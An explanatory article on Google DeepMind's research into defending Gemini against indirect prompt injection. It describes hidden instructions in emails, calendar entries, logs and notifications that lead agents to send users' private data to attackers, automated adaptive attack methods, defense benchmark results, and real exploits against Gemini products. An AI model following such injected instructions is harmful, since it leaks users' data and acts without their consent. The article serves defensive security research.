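# Chongyang Shi's work on defending Gemini against indirect prompt injection

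## Who is Chongyang Shi, and what problem does his team work on?

Chongyang Shi is a researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, who works on the security of AI agents. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as email software, on a user's behalf. Shi is the lead author of *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), an account of how his team attacked Gemini, Google's family of large language models, and then made it more resistant to attack. An indirect prompt injection is a malicious instruction that someone places in data an agent will retrieve, such as an email or a calendar entry. When the agent retrieves the data during an ordinary task, it may follow the instruction as if the user had given it.

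According to the Gemini report's contributions statement, Shi co-led the project. He designed the architectures for the attacks, the defenses, and their integration with Gemini's post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Other members of the team did most of the implementation. Google DeepMind also published a shorter public summary, *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), under the name of its Security and Privacy Research Team.

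Shi also co-wrote *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which presents CaMeL, a design that limits what an agent can do with untrusted data. The paper has ten authors, and Edoardo Debenedetti is the first. The bibliography page *Chongyang Shi* lists it under March 2025, two months before the Gemini report.

His other papers deal with related problems. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2024), which Shi co-wrote, is about how an assistant that fills in web forms should decide which of a user's details to share. It uses contextual integrity, a theory of privacy on which sharing the same fact may be appropriate in one setting but not in another. For example, a medical history belongs on a doctor's form but not on a job application. The experiment, in which nobody tried to trick the assistant, measured leakage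 as the share of fields it filled in when it should have left them blank. Prompting a model to reason about each flow of information before filling in the form worked best.

*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2025), which Shi also co-authored, considers a powerful adversary who tampers with the training data. The group trained models to answer a chosen input with a chosen text, including strings of up to 100 random characters. In a small Gemini model, further training on harmless data disabled the backdoor. The attacker in the Gemini report has much less access. They never touch the model's training and only need to get a message into somebody's inbox.

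### How an email becomes an instruction

The weakness comes from the way tool calls work. Google's developer documentation, *Function calling with the Gemini API*, describes the cycle. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of functions, with each function's name, purpose and parameters. If a function would help, the model returns a structured object with the function's name and arguments. The application, not the model, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. The model then produces its next output, which may be another call, from everything in the conversation.

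So whatever the function fetched ends up in the same prompt as the user's request, and a language model has no separate channel for the two. David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, explained the problem in December 2025 by contrasting it with an older attack, SQL injection, in which someone types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can mark a passage as data, or train a model to give the user's instructions priority, but both measures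 add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the computer security term "confused deputy", which means a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own.

This argument is about what the technology can guarantee. How often a well-trained model confuses the two has to be measured, and that is a large part of what Shi's team does.

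Their test case is an email assistant. The team described it in a blog post of January 2025, Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, and the Gemini report uses the same scenario. It runs like this:

1. Earlier in a conversation, the user has mentioned something private, such as a passport number or a social security number.
2. The user asks the agent to summarize their last email.
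3. The agent calls the email tool, and the application returns the message. An attacker wrote it. Somewhere in the text is an instruction to send the user's private details to an address that the attacker controls.
4. If the model treats the message as data, it writes a summary, and the attack has failed.
5. If the model treats the message as an instruction, its next output is a call to the send-email tool, with the attacker's address as the recipient and the passport number in the body.

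The application then sends the email. It detects nothing wrong because the call is well formed and the user gave the agent permission to send mail.

Similar attacks have since appeared in real inboxes. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported the security company Barracuda's findings on emails that contain an ordinary lure for the human reader and hidden text for the assistant that summarizes the inbox. The senders hid the text in HTML comments, invisible type, encoded strings or zero-width characters. One invoice email told the assistant to add a fake priority item to its summary, changing a supplier's payment details. The senders hoped an employee would then wire the money. Barracuda did not disclose how common the campaign was. Unlike in the team's scenario, the assistant in the invoice attack makes no forbidden tool call and only writes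 a false summary. The Gemini tests would therefore count the attack as failed, even if an employee sent the money.

### The attacker in the tests

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can do, what they know and what they want. In the Gemini report, the attacker controls the data that the agent retrieves but not what the user types. They want the private information, but they don't know what it is or what the user and the agent have been talking about.

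The attacker's job is harder because they have to write the email before the conversation happens, without knowing whether the secret will be, say, a passport number or a bank password. The same text has to work in either case. Shi and his colleagues call this adversarial text a trigger. Google points out that finding a trigger that works across many conversations is harder than getting a model to misbehave in some general way.

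The attacker's objective is short in symbols. Let $T$ be the trigger, $s$ the private data and $p$ the user's prompt, including the conversation that leads up to it. Let $A(T, s, p)$ equal 1 if the model responds by sending $s$ to the attacker, and 0 if it does anything else. The attacker looks for

$$T^{*} = \arg\max_{T}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,\,p}\,[\,A(T, s, p)\,]$$

The attacker's goal is to find the single trigger with the highest average success rate across the private data and prompts that users are likely to have. The team estimates that average by testing a finished trigger on a varied set of invented conversations. The attack success rate is the share of those conversations in which the trigger works.

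The order of the two operations matters here. The attacker chooses $T$ first, and the averaging over conversations comes afterwards. Somebody who already knew the conversation could pick a fresh trigger for each one, and would do at least as well, since

$$\max_{T}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,\,p}\,[\,A(T, s, p)\,]\ \leq\ \mathbb{E}_{s,\,p}\,\big[\max_{T} A(T, s, p)\big]$$

A colleague or an estranged spouse may know a good deal about what a person discusses with their assistant. Such an attacker would probably succeed more often than a single general-purpose trigger does.

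How much an attacker can see while developing the trigger also matters. With black-box access, they can only submit text to the model and read its output. With gray-box access, they can also see how likely the model was to make the tool call they want, even when it didn't make the call, but they still can't see the model's internal weights. These probabilities help the attacker refine the trigger. For example, if a change of wording raises the chance of the forbidden call from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, a black-box attacker will most likely see two failures and learn nothing from them, while a gray-box attacker will see the tenfold improvement and keep the new wording. The team's automated attacks include some of each kind. Few outsiders have gray-box access to a commercial product, but testing with it is still useful because, as Google notes, weak attacks reveal little about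 how vulnerable a system is.

The team's tests have three limits. They use only text, so they don't cover instructions hidden in images or audio. They try only attacks that need one extra tool call, although Gemini can chain calls together, which would make other attacks possible. They also test the core model without the other safeguards in Google's products. The first two limits mean that the tests miss some of the danger. The third means that they may overstate it, because a filter or a request for confirmation might still stop an injection that fools the model. An attack success rate from these experiments therefore describes the model alone and is not the chance that a Gemini user will lose their data.

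### Safety and security

Shi and his colleagues think existing work on making models refuse harmful requests does not solve much of this problem, because they distinguish safety from security. They use "safety" to mean avoiding harmful content and behaviour, so a safe model declines to write hate speech no matter who asks. "Security" means protecting against an adversary who turns the system against its user.

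The text of the email with the passport number in it is harmless. A user booking a trip through a travel agent might ask for exactly the same email, and a good assistant would send it. The request is wrong because of who wrote it, so a model that has learned to recognize bad requests by their content won't detect the problem. Even a model that never produced a harmful sentence could forward the passport number to a thief. Being good at following instructions doesn't protect the model either, because unless it has learned whose instructions count, it may follow the attacker's more competently.

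The difference affects the team's methods. One of their attacks began as a technique for making chatbots violate safety policies, and Google had to adjust it before it was useful for finding security violations.

It also affects what counts as a good score. A chatbot that refuses 99% of harmful requests from ordinary users has done fairly well. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes often about prompt injection, argued in response to the January post that a security filter that stops 99% of attacks is close to worthless, because adversaries look for the remaining 1% and need only one success. He was "nervous about the overall approach", which he took to be aimed at building a robust filter. His argument is easy to see with email, where attempts cost almost nothing. A trigger that works one time in a hundred, sent to 100,000 people with something to steal, would rob about a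 thousand of them.

Willison's arithmetic is right, but his objection is a stronger argument against relying on a filter than against measuring one. Google said in its January post that no single defense would solve the problem entirely, and it has not become more optimistic since. Gavish (2026) wrote for the company's GenAI Security Team, in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, that this is not a technical problem one solves and then leaves behind.

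The same caution runs through the lessons that give the Gemini report its title. In the plainer terms of the summary by Google DeepMind, they fit into five sentences:

1. Searching for weaknesses by hand is too slow for models that change this quickly, so developers need automated attacks that run all the time.
2. A defense that has only faced static attacks, which take no account of it, gives a false sense of security, and a proper test uses adaptive attacks that someone has optimized against the defended system.
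3. Training a model on injection attacks makes it better at ignoring them, without much cost to its ordinary work.
4. No model becomes completely immune, so the realistic aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive.
5. A hardened model still needs other layers of protection around it, an approach that security engineers call defense in depth.

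## Why do static tests overstate how well a defense works?

Testing a defense on a list of known attacks can make it score well, but real attackers aren't limited to that list. Shi and colleagues measured how much this matters by attacking eight defenses, first with static triggers and then with adaptive ones.

### How the team measures an attack

For each scenario, the team generated 2,000 synthetic conversations and split them into training, validation and test sets. This keeps the search for a trigger separate from the final measurement. An attack that only exploits quirks of the training conversations will do badly on the test set, as it would in an inbox the attacker hasn't seen.

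*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* counts an attack as successful only when the model makes the correct tool call and the call contains the private data. If the model says it will send a passport number but doesn't, or sends the attacker an empty email, the attack counts as a failure.

Four automated attacks search for the triggers. They differ in what they can see and in what they try to improve.

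Actor Critic has gray-box access. The attacker's language model proposes a trigger, and the target system returns the probability that the attack would succeed. The attacker's model uses that probability to improve the trigger, and the cycle repeats.

Beam Search needs the same probabilities but doesn't require the trigger to be well written. According to Google, the attack starts with a plain request for the data and adds random tokens to the end. It keeps the new tokens if they raise $P(T)$, the probability that the model makes the attacker's call after reading trigger $T$, and removes them otherwise.

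Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which Google adapted from attacks on chatbots, has only black-box access, so it needs a substitute for the target's probabilities. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used a version in which an attacking model writes several variations of a trigger, the software discards the off-topic ones, and the target responds to the rest. Another model scores each response from 1 to 10. Unlike a record of success or failure, this score gives partial credit for near misses.

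The fourth attack, Linear Generation, works through candidates in sequence instead of growing a tree. The comparison of defenses uses only the other three attacks.

In every scenario, at least one attack succeeded more than 70% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with no added defense. An attacker could produce a highly successful trigger for less than $10, then send the same text to any number of people.

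### Eight defenses, attacked twice

Four of the defenses change what the model reads. The in-context defense adds examples of injections with correct responses. Spotlighting marks the retrieved data so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. Paraphrasing uses a model to reword the retrieved data before it is processed, to try to break triggers that depend on exact wording. The warning defense adds a caution about such attacks to the prompt.

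The other four try to catch an attack and block it. A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds improbable. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Strings of random tokens score high and ordinary sentences score low, so the filter works much better against the output of Beam Search than against a fluent email. In self-reflection, the model examines its own response. One classifier inspects the retrieved data for signs of an injection, and another checks the agent's behavior against the user's instructions. An attack fails if any of these detectors catches it, regardless of what the model would otherwise have done.

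The table gives the highest attack success rate (ASR) that any of the three attacks achieved against each defense on Gemini 2.0.

| Defense | Highest static ASR | Highest adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|
| In-context examples | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | 44.2% | 66.2% |
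| Retrieved-data classifier | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Spotlighting is the clearest case of a misleading static test. Static Actor Critic triggers succeeded against it 18.0% of the time, so a developer who ran only that test would have concluded that spotlighting stops more than four attacks in five. When the team let Actor Critic optimize against the model with the same defense switched on, the success rate rose to 82.4%.

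The spotlighting row starts at 75.2% because another static attack already worked against it. A developer who had tried all three sets of old triggers would have known that spotlighting was weak. How much a static test overstates a defense's strength depends a good deal on which old attacks the tester picks.

### Why some scores went down

The Gemini report covers 24 pairings of eight defenses with three attacks. According to the report, the defense did equally well or worse under adaptive attack in 16 of them. Its tables show that the defense did worse in 15, equally well in one, and better in the other eight.

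That count alone is fairly weak evidence. A fair coin tossed 23 times lands heads at least 15 times in about one run out of ten, and these pairings aren't independent, since the same attack or defense appears in several of them. The large jumps are more persuasive, and so is a simple argument about what an adaptive attacker can do.

Let $R_D(T)$ be the success rate of trigger $T$ against a model with defense $D$, and let $T_0$ be the old static trigger. An attacker who knows about the defense may use any trigger, including the old one. Therefore

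$$\max_{T} R_D(T) \geq R_D(T_0)$$

The best adaptive attack is at least as effective as the static one, because an attacker can always reuse the static trigger. When the measured adaptive score is lower, the search failed to find a trigger as good as one that already existed. Against the perplexity filter, for example, the static trigger worked 99.8% of the time and the adaptive one 75.0%.

Shi and his colleagues explain the falls this way too. A defense can spoil the signal the optimizer relies on without making the model robust. Beam Search, for example, keeps a change only if $P(T)$ rises. If the defense makes $P(T)$ equally low for every candidate, the search has no basis for choosing between them and stops making progress. A good trigger may still exist, and an attacker using another method may find it.

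*RAISED* (2026), a later paper on training agents to resist injections, reports the same problem in a test of its method against an attacker that learns by trial and error. For most combinations of model and defense, the attacker's reward stayed at exactly zero, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as a good result, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

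The higher attack success rate in each row of the table is therefore the better measure of a defense. The choice matters most for the retrieved-data classifier, which looks strong at 14.8% but weak at 68.2%. By the higher rate, at least one attack succeeded more than 66% of the time against six of the eight defenses. Only the warning and the user-instruction classifier did much better.

The team concludes that developers need both static and adaptive tests. Google DeepMind's public summary emphasizes adaptive attacks, which is reasonable advice for people who have never run one, but using both is safer. Replaying old triggers takes little effort and sometimes finds a vulnerability that the optimizer missed.

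### One scenario, and the cost of blocking too much

All the numbers in the table come from a single scenario, and the authors suspect that the best defenses overfit to it. This could happen because the user in the scenario asks for a summary of an email, which never requires the agent to send any email. The task is therefore about as easy as possible for a classifier that compares the agent's actions with the user's request.

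Many real requests are vaguer. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts users' requests by how much they leave to the retrieved content, from those that specify the action and every detail to those that ask the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list. The paper tested adaptive attacks on PIGuard, a classifier built to catch injections, using an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time on fully specified requests and 54.2% when the user left the action open, because an injection can then look like another item on the list rather than an order.

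PIGuard inspects retrieved data, so this finding doesn't directly apply to the team's user-instruction classifier. Ma and colleagues also tested defenses that restrict the agent to actions derived from the user's request. Several of these resisted attacks well even on open-ended requests, often by allowing only tools that read data. One of them, DRIFT, reduced the GPT-4o-mini agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 18 percentage points.

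An attack success rate doesn't measure how often a defense flags harmless content, so a classifier that flagged every email would score perfectly and be useless. The team checked its defenses for side effects on Gemini 1.5, an earlier generation, and found that the retrieved-data classifier wrongly flagged 82.1% of harmless cases on Flash, the smaller and faster model. The attack results come from a different generation, so the two findings don't describe a single system, but the false alarms are a reason to distrust even the classifier's good score against adaptive attacks.

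Detectors have improved since then, though false alarms remain common. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on web pages with and without injections. GPT-6 Astra, prompted to act as a detector, wrongly flagged about 14 to 15% of harmless pages. A much smaller model they trained for this wrongly flagged 1.35% to 7.40%, depending on the page's format. They also found that some models recognize an injection when asked to look for one but still follow it during a task, so a model's skill at spotting attacks is poor evidence of whether it will resist them as an agent.

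### Do later tests agree?

The broadest confirmation came five months after the Gemini report, in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with that report. The paper tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's rules. The original evaluations of most of these defenses found attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

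Spotlighting was one of the 12 defenses. On AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks with planted injections, the static attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. This gap is bigger than the one Shi's team found, but the tasks and the attack were different.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defense could be broken at all, using the attack they thought most likely to work against it and setting no tight limit on computing power. Their results therefore don't measure what an ordinary criminal would achieve, and the researchers warn against comparing the numbers across defenses. The results do refute the claim that these defenses are robust.

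Ma and colleagues gave their attacker much less information. It could see only whether an injection had worked, didn't know which defense it faced, and had six rounds to improve each injection. PIGuard, which had stopped every static attack, let through 28.0% of the adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nasr's group had reached a 71% success rate against the same classifier by feeding its confidence scores back to the attacker. The comparison is rough because the target models differ, but it suggests that the success rate of adaptive attacks against a defense depends on how much the attacker can see and how long they keep trying.

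A static test can also mislead when its attack rarely works even without a defense. In the *AutoDojo* experiments, the static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, with no defense installed, so even a defense that did nothing would have appeared to work almost perfectly.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They took the highest attack success rate against each defense and averaged these rates across defenses. On one small open model, the average rose from 21.7% under static attack to 41.8% under adaptive attack, and on another the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the increase could come from the choice of cases, because to save money they ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases selected as vulnerable, while the static figure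 covers all 420.

Chen and colleagues started from injections found on real websites, which answers the complaint that laboratory attacks are artificial. Unmodified, these injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks. When a model revised each failed injection based on the agent's response, the average success rate across the tested agents reached 78.79%, and the highest was 95.41%. The attacks targeted the agents themselves rather than an added defense, but the same lesson applies to defenses. Current attacks may have low success rates only because attackers haven't needed to improve them.

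Some evidence, mostly from stronger models, points the other way. In the experiments by Hofer and colleagues, TAP succeeded about 45% of the time against a small open model and about 5% of the time against GPT-5. Injections optimized on the small models didn't transfer to GPT-5. More capable attacker models wrote better injections, though some with strong safety training refused to write any. But the 5% for GPT-5 is an average over single attempts. With four independent attempts per task, TAP succeeded at least once on about 30% of tasks.

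Human attackers have had similar trouble. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. By the fall of 2026, attacks reused from the competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models, and the only adaptive attacker with openly available code also had very little success.

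Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), a Google DeepMind group that includes Shi, tested whether models that seemed robust on public tests could resist a stronger attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* replaces the single attacking model with teams of agents that work in parallel, share notes and build on the best triggers found so far. The software can also save successful approaches for later searches. The teams reliably fooled the models, including versions of Gemini running without their external safeguards. The targets' resistance fell significantly as the attacking models became more capable.

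An adaptive test can also overstate how well a defense works if the attacker is too weak. A developer who had relied on the openly available attacker would have tested adaptively, as the Gemini report recommends, and still overestimated the defense.

The new test also has a limitation. Kurakin and colleagues made the attacker's goal a random, usually harmless tool call, such as recording someone's vital signs during a task about booking a tutor. They wanted to test whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source when nothing about the request looks dangerous. A model that fails this test might still refuse to email a passport number to a stranger.

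## How far did training harden Gemini 2.5, and what surrounds the model?

All eight of those defenses leave the model unchanged. Shi and his colleagues also trained Gemini 2.5 itself on injection attacks paired with the responses they wanted. This is generally called adversarial training, and Google DeepMind also calls it model hardening.

### How the training worked

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes the process in this order:

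1. The team generated varied conversations in which a user asks an agent to do something that requires tools.
2. They inserted triggers into these conversations, using ones that had already succeeded as attacks.
3. They produced safe responses to the poisoned conversations and filtered the results.
4. They trained the model on this data, first with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce example responses, and then with reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own responses and the training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

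A safe response here ignores the planted instruction and completes the user's task rather than refusing it. If the user asked for a summary of an email with an instruction planted in it, the model should still write the summary.

In its standard form, supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ so that the safe response $y$ becomes more probable after a conversation $x$ that contains a trigger $T$:

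$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,T,\,y)}\,[-\log p_{\theta}(y \mid x, T)]$$

The average covers only the triggers in the training data, so the model may not learn to ignore others. To test whether the training carried over to unfamiliar tools, the team trained the model on email tools and held out calendar tools for the test. A model that had learned only to distrust emails would be no better at resisting an injection in a calendar entry.

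### What the attacks achieved afterwards

The team ran three of its automated attacks against Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 in both scenarios. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Scenario | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 46.2 |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 25.4 |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 70.6 |
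| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% | 5.4 |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% | 37.2 |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% | 98.6 |

Shi and colleagues report a 47% reduction. That number is the mean of the last column:

$$\frac{46.2 + 25.4 + 70.6 + 5.4 + 37.2 + 98.6}{6} \approx 47.2$$

The average attack success rate fell from 89.4% to 42.1%, a drop of 47 percentage points and a relative reduction of about 53%. Reading the reported figure of 47 as a relative reduction therefore slightly understates the result.

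A bigger problem with the average is that Beam Search accounts for 60% of the total fall. Without it, the mean fall is 28.6 points. Beam Search can stall, so its score of zero may mean either that the model now ignores such triggers or that the search never got started.

An attacker will use whichever method works best, and training lowered the highest success rate much more for email (from 99.8% to 53.6%) than for the calendar (from 100% to 94.6%). The averages hide this difference, because the mean fall was almost the same for email (47.4 points) and the calendar (47.1 points). Some of the protection carried over to the calendar's new tools, since Actor Critic's success rate fell even more there than for email, but TAP's barely fell.

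Training looked much more effective in the team's static test, where the attack success rate on a fixed set of 1,799 prompts fell from 92% to 18%. TAP still succeeded on the calendar more than 90% of the time.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from the adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in other ways that could have made it easier or harder to fool.

Google's technical report on the model family, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives the same email results for Flash and adds results for the larger version, Pro. TAP did worse against Pro, at 30.8%, but Actor Critic reached 61.4% and Beam Search 63.8%. Beam Search's near-total failure against Flash therefore does not predict its success against the rest of the family. The report also gives Beam Search's success rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash as 67.2%, while Shi's team reports 74.8%. If two measurements of the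 same attack can differ by more than seven points, TAP's 5.4-point fall in the calendar results may not mean much.

### Capability and usefulness

Shi and his colleagues warn that a smarter model may not resist these attacks without special training, since skill at following instructions can also help the attacker. It may also understand a complicated trigger that a weaker model would fail to parse.

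*Gemini 2.5* provides some evidence for this. TAP succeeded 82.2% of the time against Gemini 1.5 Flash, 98.4% against its more capable successor, 2.0 Flash, and 64.8% against the cut-down 2.0 Flash-Lite. The report attributes Flash-Lite's lower rates to its lower capability. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which tests agents in simulated work settings, has a more literal example. On its legal tasks, injections worked 30.9% of the time against OSS-120B and 58 to 66% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OSS-120B had weaker safety training, but it did better because it handled long contexts poorly and missed the injected text.

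More capable models aren't always more vulnerable, though. Actor Critic and Beam Search were both less successful against 2.0 Flash than against 1.5 Flash. On the same legal tasks, only about one injection in ten succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time. In the public competition described earlier, where success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models, Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's family and training mattered more than its capability. This suggests that developers can make a capable model resistant, which is encouraging for adversarial training.

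It is less clear whether adversarial training can harden a model without making it less useful. The main evidence that it did not harm Gemini's usefulness is a leaderboard score of 1392. That score belongs to the finished model, and the other improvements in Gemini 2.5 could easily hide a modest loss. A cleaner test would compare two copies of the model that differ only in adversarial training. It would include tasks in which the user wants the agent to act on instructions it retrieves, such as the items on a to-do list, because an overtrained model would be most likely to fail there.

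It would also check whether the agent finishes its work while under attack. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections against agents, measures this separately from attack success. Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the less susceptible models, with 8.4% of attacks succeeding, but it completed only 52.6% of its tasks when the data contained an injection, compared with 75.0% without one. In most of the cases where it didn't complete the task under attack, the attack failed too.

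### Newer Gemini models

Gemini 2.5 is more than a year old, and comparable figures for its successors are hard to find. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives no attack success rate for indirect prompt injection. It lists jailbreaks as one of the model's two main risks.

Outside tests have produced a wide range of results:

- On the legal tasks in *DTap*, injections succeeded 56.3% of the time against an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro.
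- In *LivePI* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest attack success rate of five models, at 29.6%, though two others were within three points of it.
- In *INFUSE*, attacks compromised Gemini 3 Flash Preview in 20.2% of runs, close to the average for all models. The rate for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview was 41.9%, which shows that a smaller model isn't always the safer one.

These numbers can't be compared to find a trend, because the tasks, the attacks and the software around the model all differ. In *LivePI*, for example, injections through group chats worked against every model, apparently in part because of how the agent handled chat messages, while injections through email worked between 2% and 20% of the time. The samples can also be small, as with the 20.2% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which represents 19 successes in 94 runs. None of the three benchmarks repeats the team's email and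 calendar scenarios, so their results don't show whether Gemini has become more resistant to injection since 2.5.

There is even less evidence about the newest model, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced on October 28 in *Gemini 4 Carbon* as Google's strongest. The security company PromptArmor says that its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one on which any attack on Gemini 4 Carbon has succeeded. PromptArmor is advertising its product, but its claim fits the finding that attacks left over from the public competition rarely work on recent Gemini models. The claim doesn't show that the model is nearly immune, since Google DeepMind's own teams of attacking agents reliably fooled Gemini in 2026.

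### Why the model needs other layers

The team argues for defense in depth because developers can use adversarial training against known attacks but can't list every possible attack. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ different triggers that are 100 tokens long. Most are harmless gibberish, but no one can check them all.

The team then tested the hardened model with the warning, a short caution in the prompt that had done well on Gemini 2.0. With the warning added, TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. The rate on the unhardened Gemini 2.0 with the same warning had been 10.8%.

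This is good evidence that a second layer can help a great deal, and weaker evidence that the two layers strengthen each other. Training had lowered TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario by 5.4 points, and a few sentences of warning lowered it by another 88.4. The 10.8% comes from the email scenario, so comparing it with 6.2% doesn't isolate what the training contributed. The result does ease the worry about overfitting to the email scenario, since the warning also worked in the calendar scenario.

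How much an extra layer is worth depends on whether the layers fail together. If $F_i$ is the event that layer $i$ fails to stop an attack, then the chance that the attack gets through all $k$ layers is

$$P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_k \mid F_1,\dots,F_{k-1})$$

Suppose an injection fools the model half the time, and a classifier misses one injection in ten. If the failures are unrelated, 5% of attacks succeed. But an attacker may optimize an email to fool both at once. In the worst case, the classifier misses almost every injection that fools the model, so it adds almost no protection.

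This is a reason to prefer layers that work in different ways. A rule against sending mail to unknown addresses doesn't depend on how persuasive a malicious email is, because the software enforcing it never reads the email. CaMeL takes this idea much further.

### What Google has put around Gemini

A month after the team's paper appeared, Google described its own layers of defense in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). Classifiers, which Google was still rolling out at the time, first check emails and files for malicious instructions and remove any they detect. The prompt then includes reminders to stick to the user's task and ignore instructions in the content, which sounds a lot like the team's warning defense.

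Other measures apply to the model's output. Gemini doesn't display images from external URLs, because an injected instruction could make the model put stolen data in an image's URL, and loading the image would send that data to the attacker. It also removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service flags as suspicious. Gemini may ask the user to confirm risky actions, such as deleting calendar events, and it notifies the user when a defense has stopped something.

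By April 2026, Google had more ways to keep these defenses current. Gavish describes a central policy engine that holds the fixed rules, including which tool calls are allowed and how the agent may chain them. Staff can change these rules quickly when a new attack appears, without retraining a model. Google also keeps a catalog of known attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports. It generates variants of each attack and uses them to retrain the classifiers, revise the prompts and harden Gemini further.

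Both posts describe the defenses, but neither reports how often an injection gets past any of the layers. Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but it does so with a separate filter for ordinary email threats. The 75% increase reported in Gavish is in synthetic data generation. The post says that Google runs simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other products with each defense switched on and off, which is the right experiment, but it doesn't include the results.

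Outside testing of Gemini 2.5 leaves the same gap. *Gemini 2.5* says that independent groups tested an early version of Pro for indirect prompt injection, including weaknesses in its function calls, but gives no success rates. Flash, the model with the largest published improvement on Beam Search, had no external safety testing at that point. The published measurements therefore cover only the model itself, and the defense layers around it are described but not measured.

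### Attacks on Gemini products

Security researchers have found ways through the finished products, which at least shows where the layers can fail.

Tenable, a security company, found that malicious text can reach Gemini through data that a user wouldn't think of as a message. In one attack, the researchers put an instruction in the field that a web browser uses to identify itself. The website recorded it in a log, and Gemini Cloud Assist, a tool for people who run software on Google's cloud, read it when summarizing the log. In another, they planted a search query in the victim's history, where Gemini's search personalization would later read it. Google has since fixed these flaws.

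Another group attacked the confirmation step. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*, reported that the company SafeBreach could inject instructions into Gemini through notifications on an Android phone. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞*, explained how the researchers got users to approve actions unknowingly. In one version, the victim saw a harmless question in their own language, such as whether to turn on a lamp, followed by text in a language they couldn't read. When they said yes to the question, Gemini treated this as consent to the instruction in the other language. A second version targeted people using Gemini by voice. The researchers hid the real question inside a link, which Gemini doesn't read aloud, so the victim answered it without hearing it.

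The attack could operate smart home devices or quietly change a phone number in the victim's contacts. SafeBreach reported it to Google in August 2025, and Google mitigated the problem in mid-November by improving its content classifiers. The improved classifiers may stop these messages, but the confirmation step still depends on the user understanding what they are agreeing to.

Fixed rules can fail too. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes an attack on a Google tool that lets Gemini respond to activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public project. The researchers put an injection in an issue and gained full editing rights over a Google Cloud project. The tool had an allowlist meant to limit which actions the agent could take, but it was broken, and a file of credentials had leaked.

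## What does CaMeL guarantee, and where do its guarantees end?

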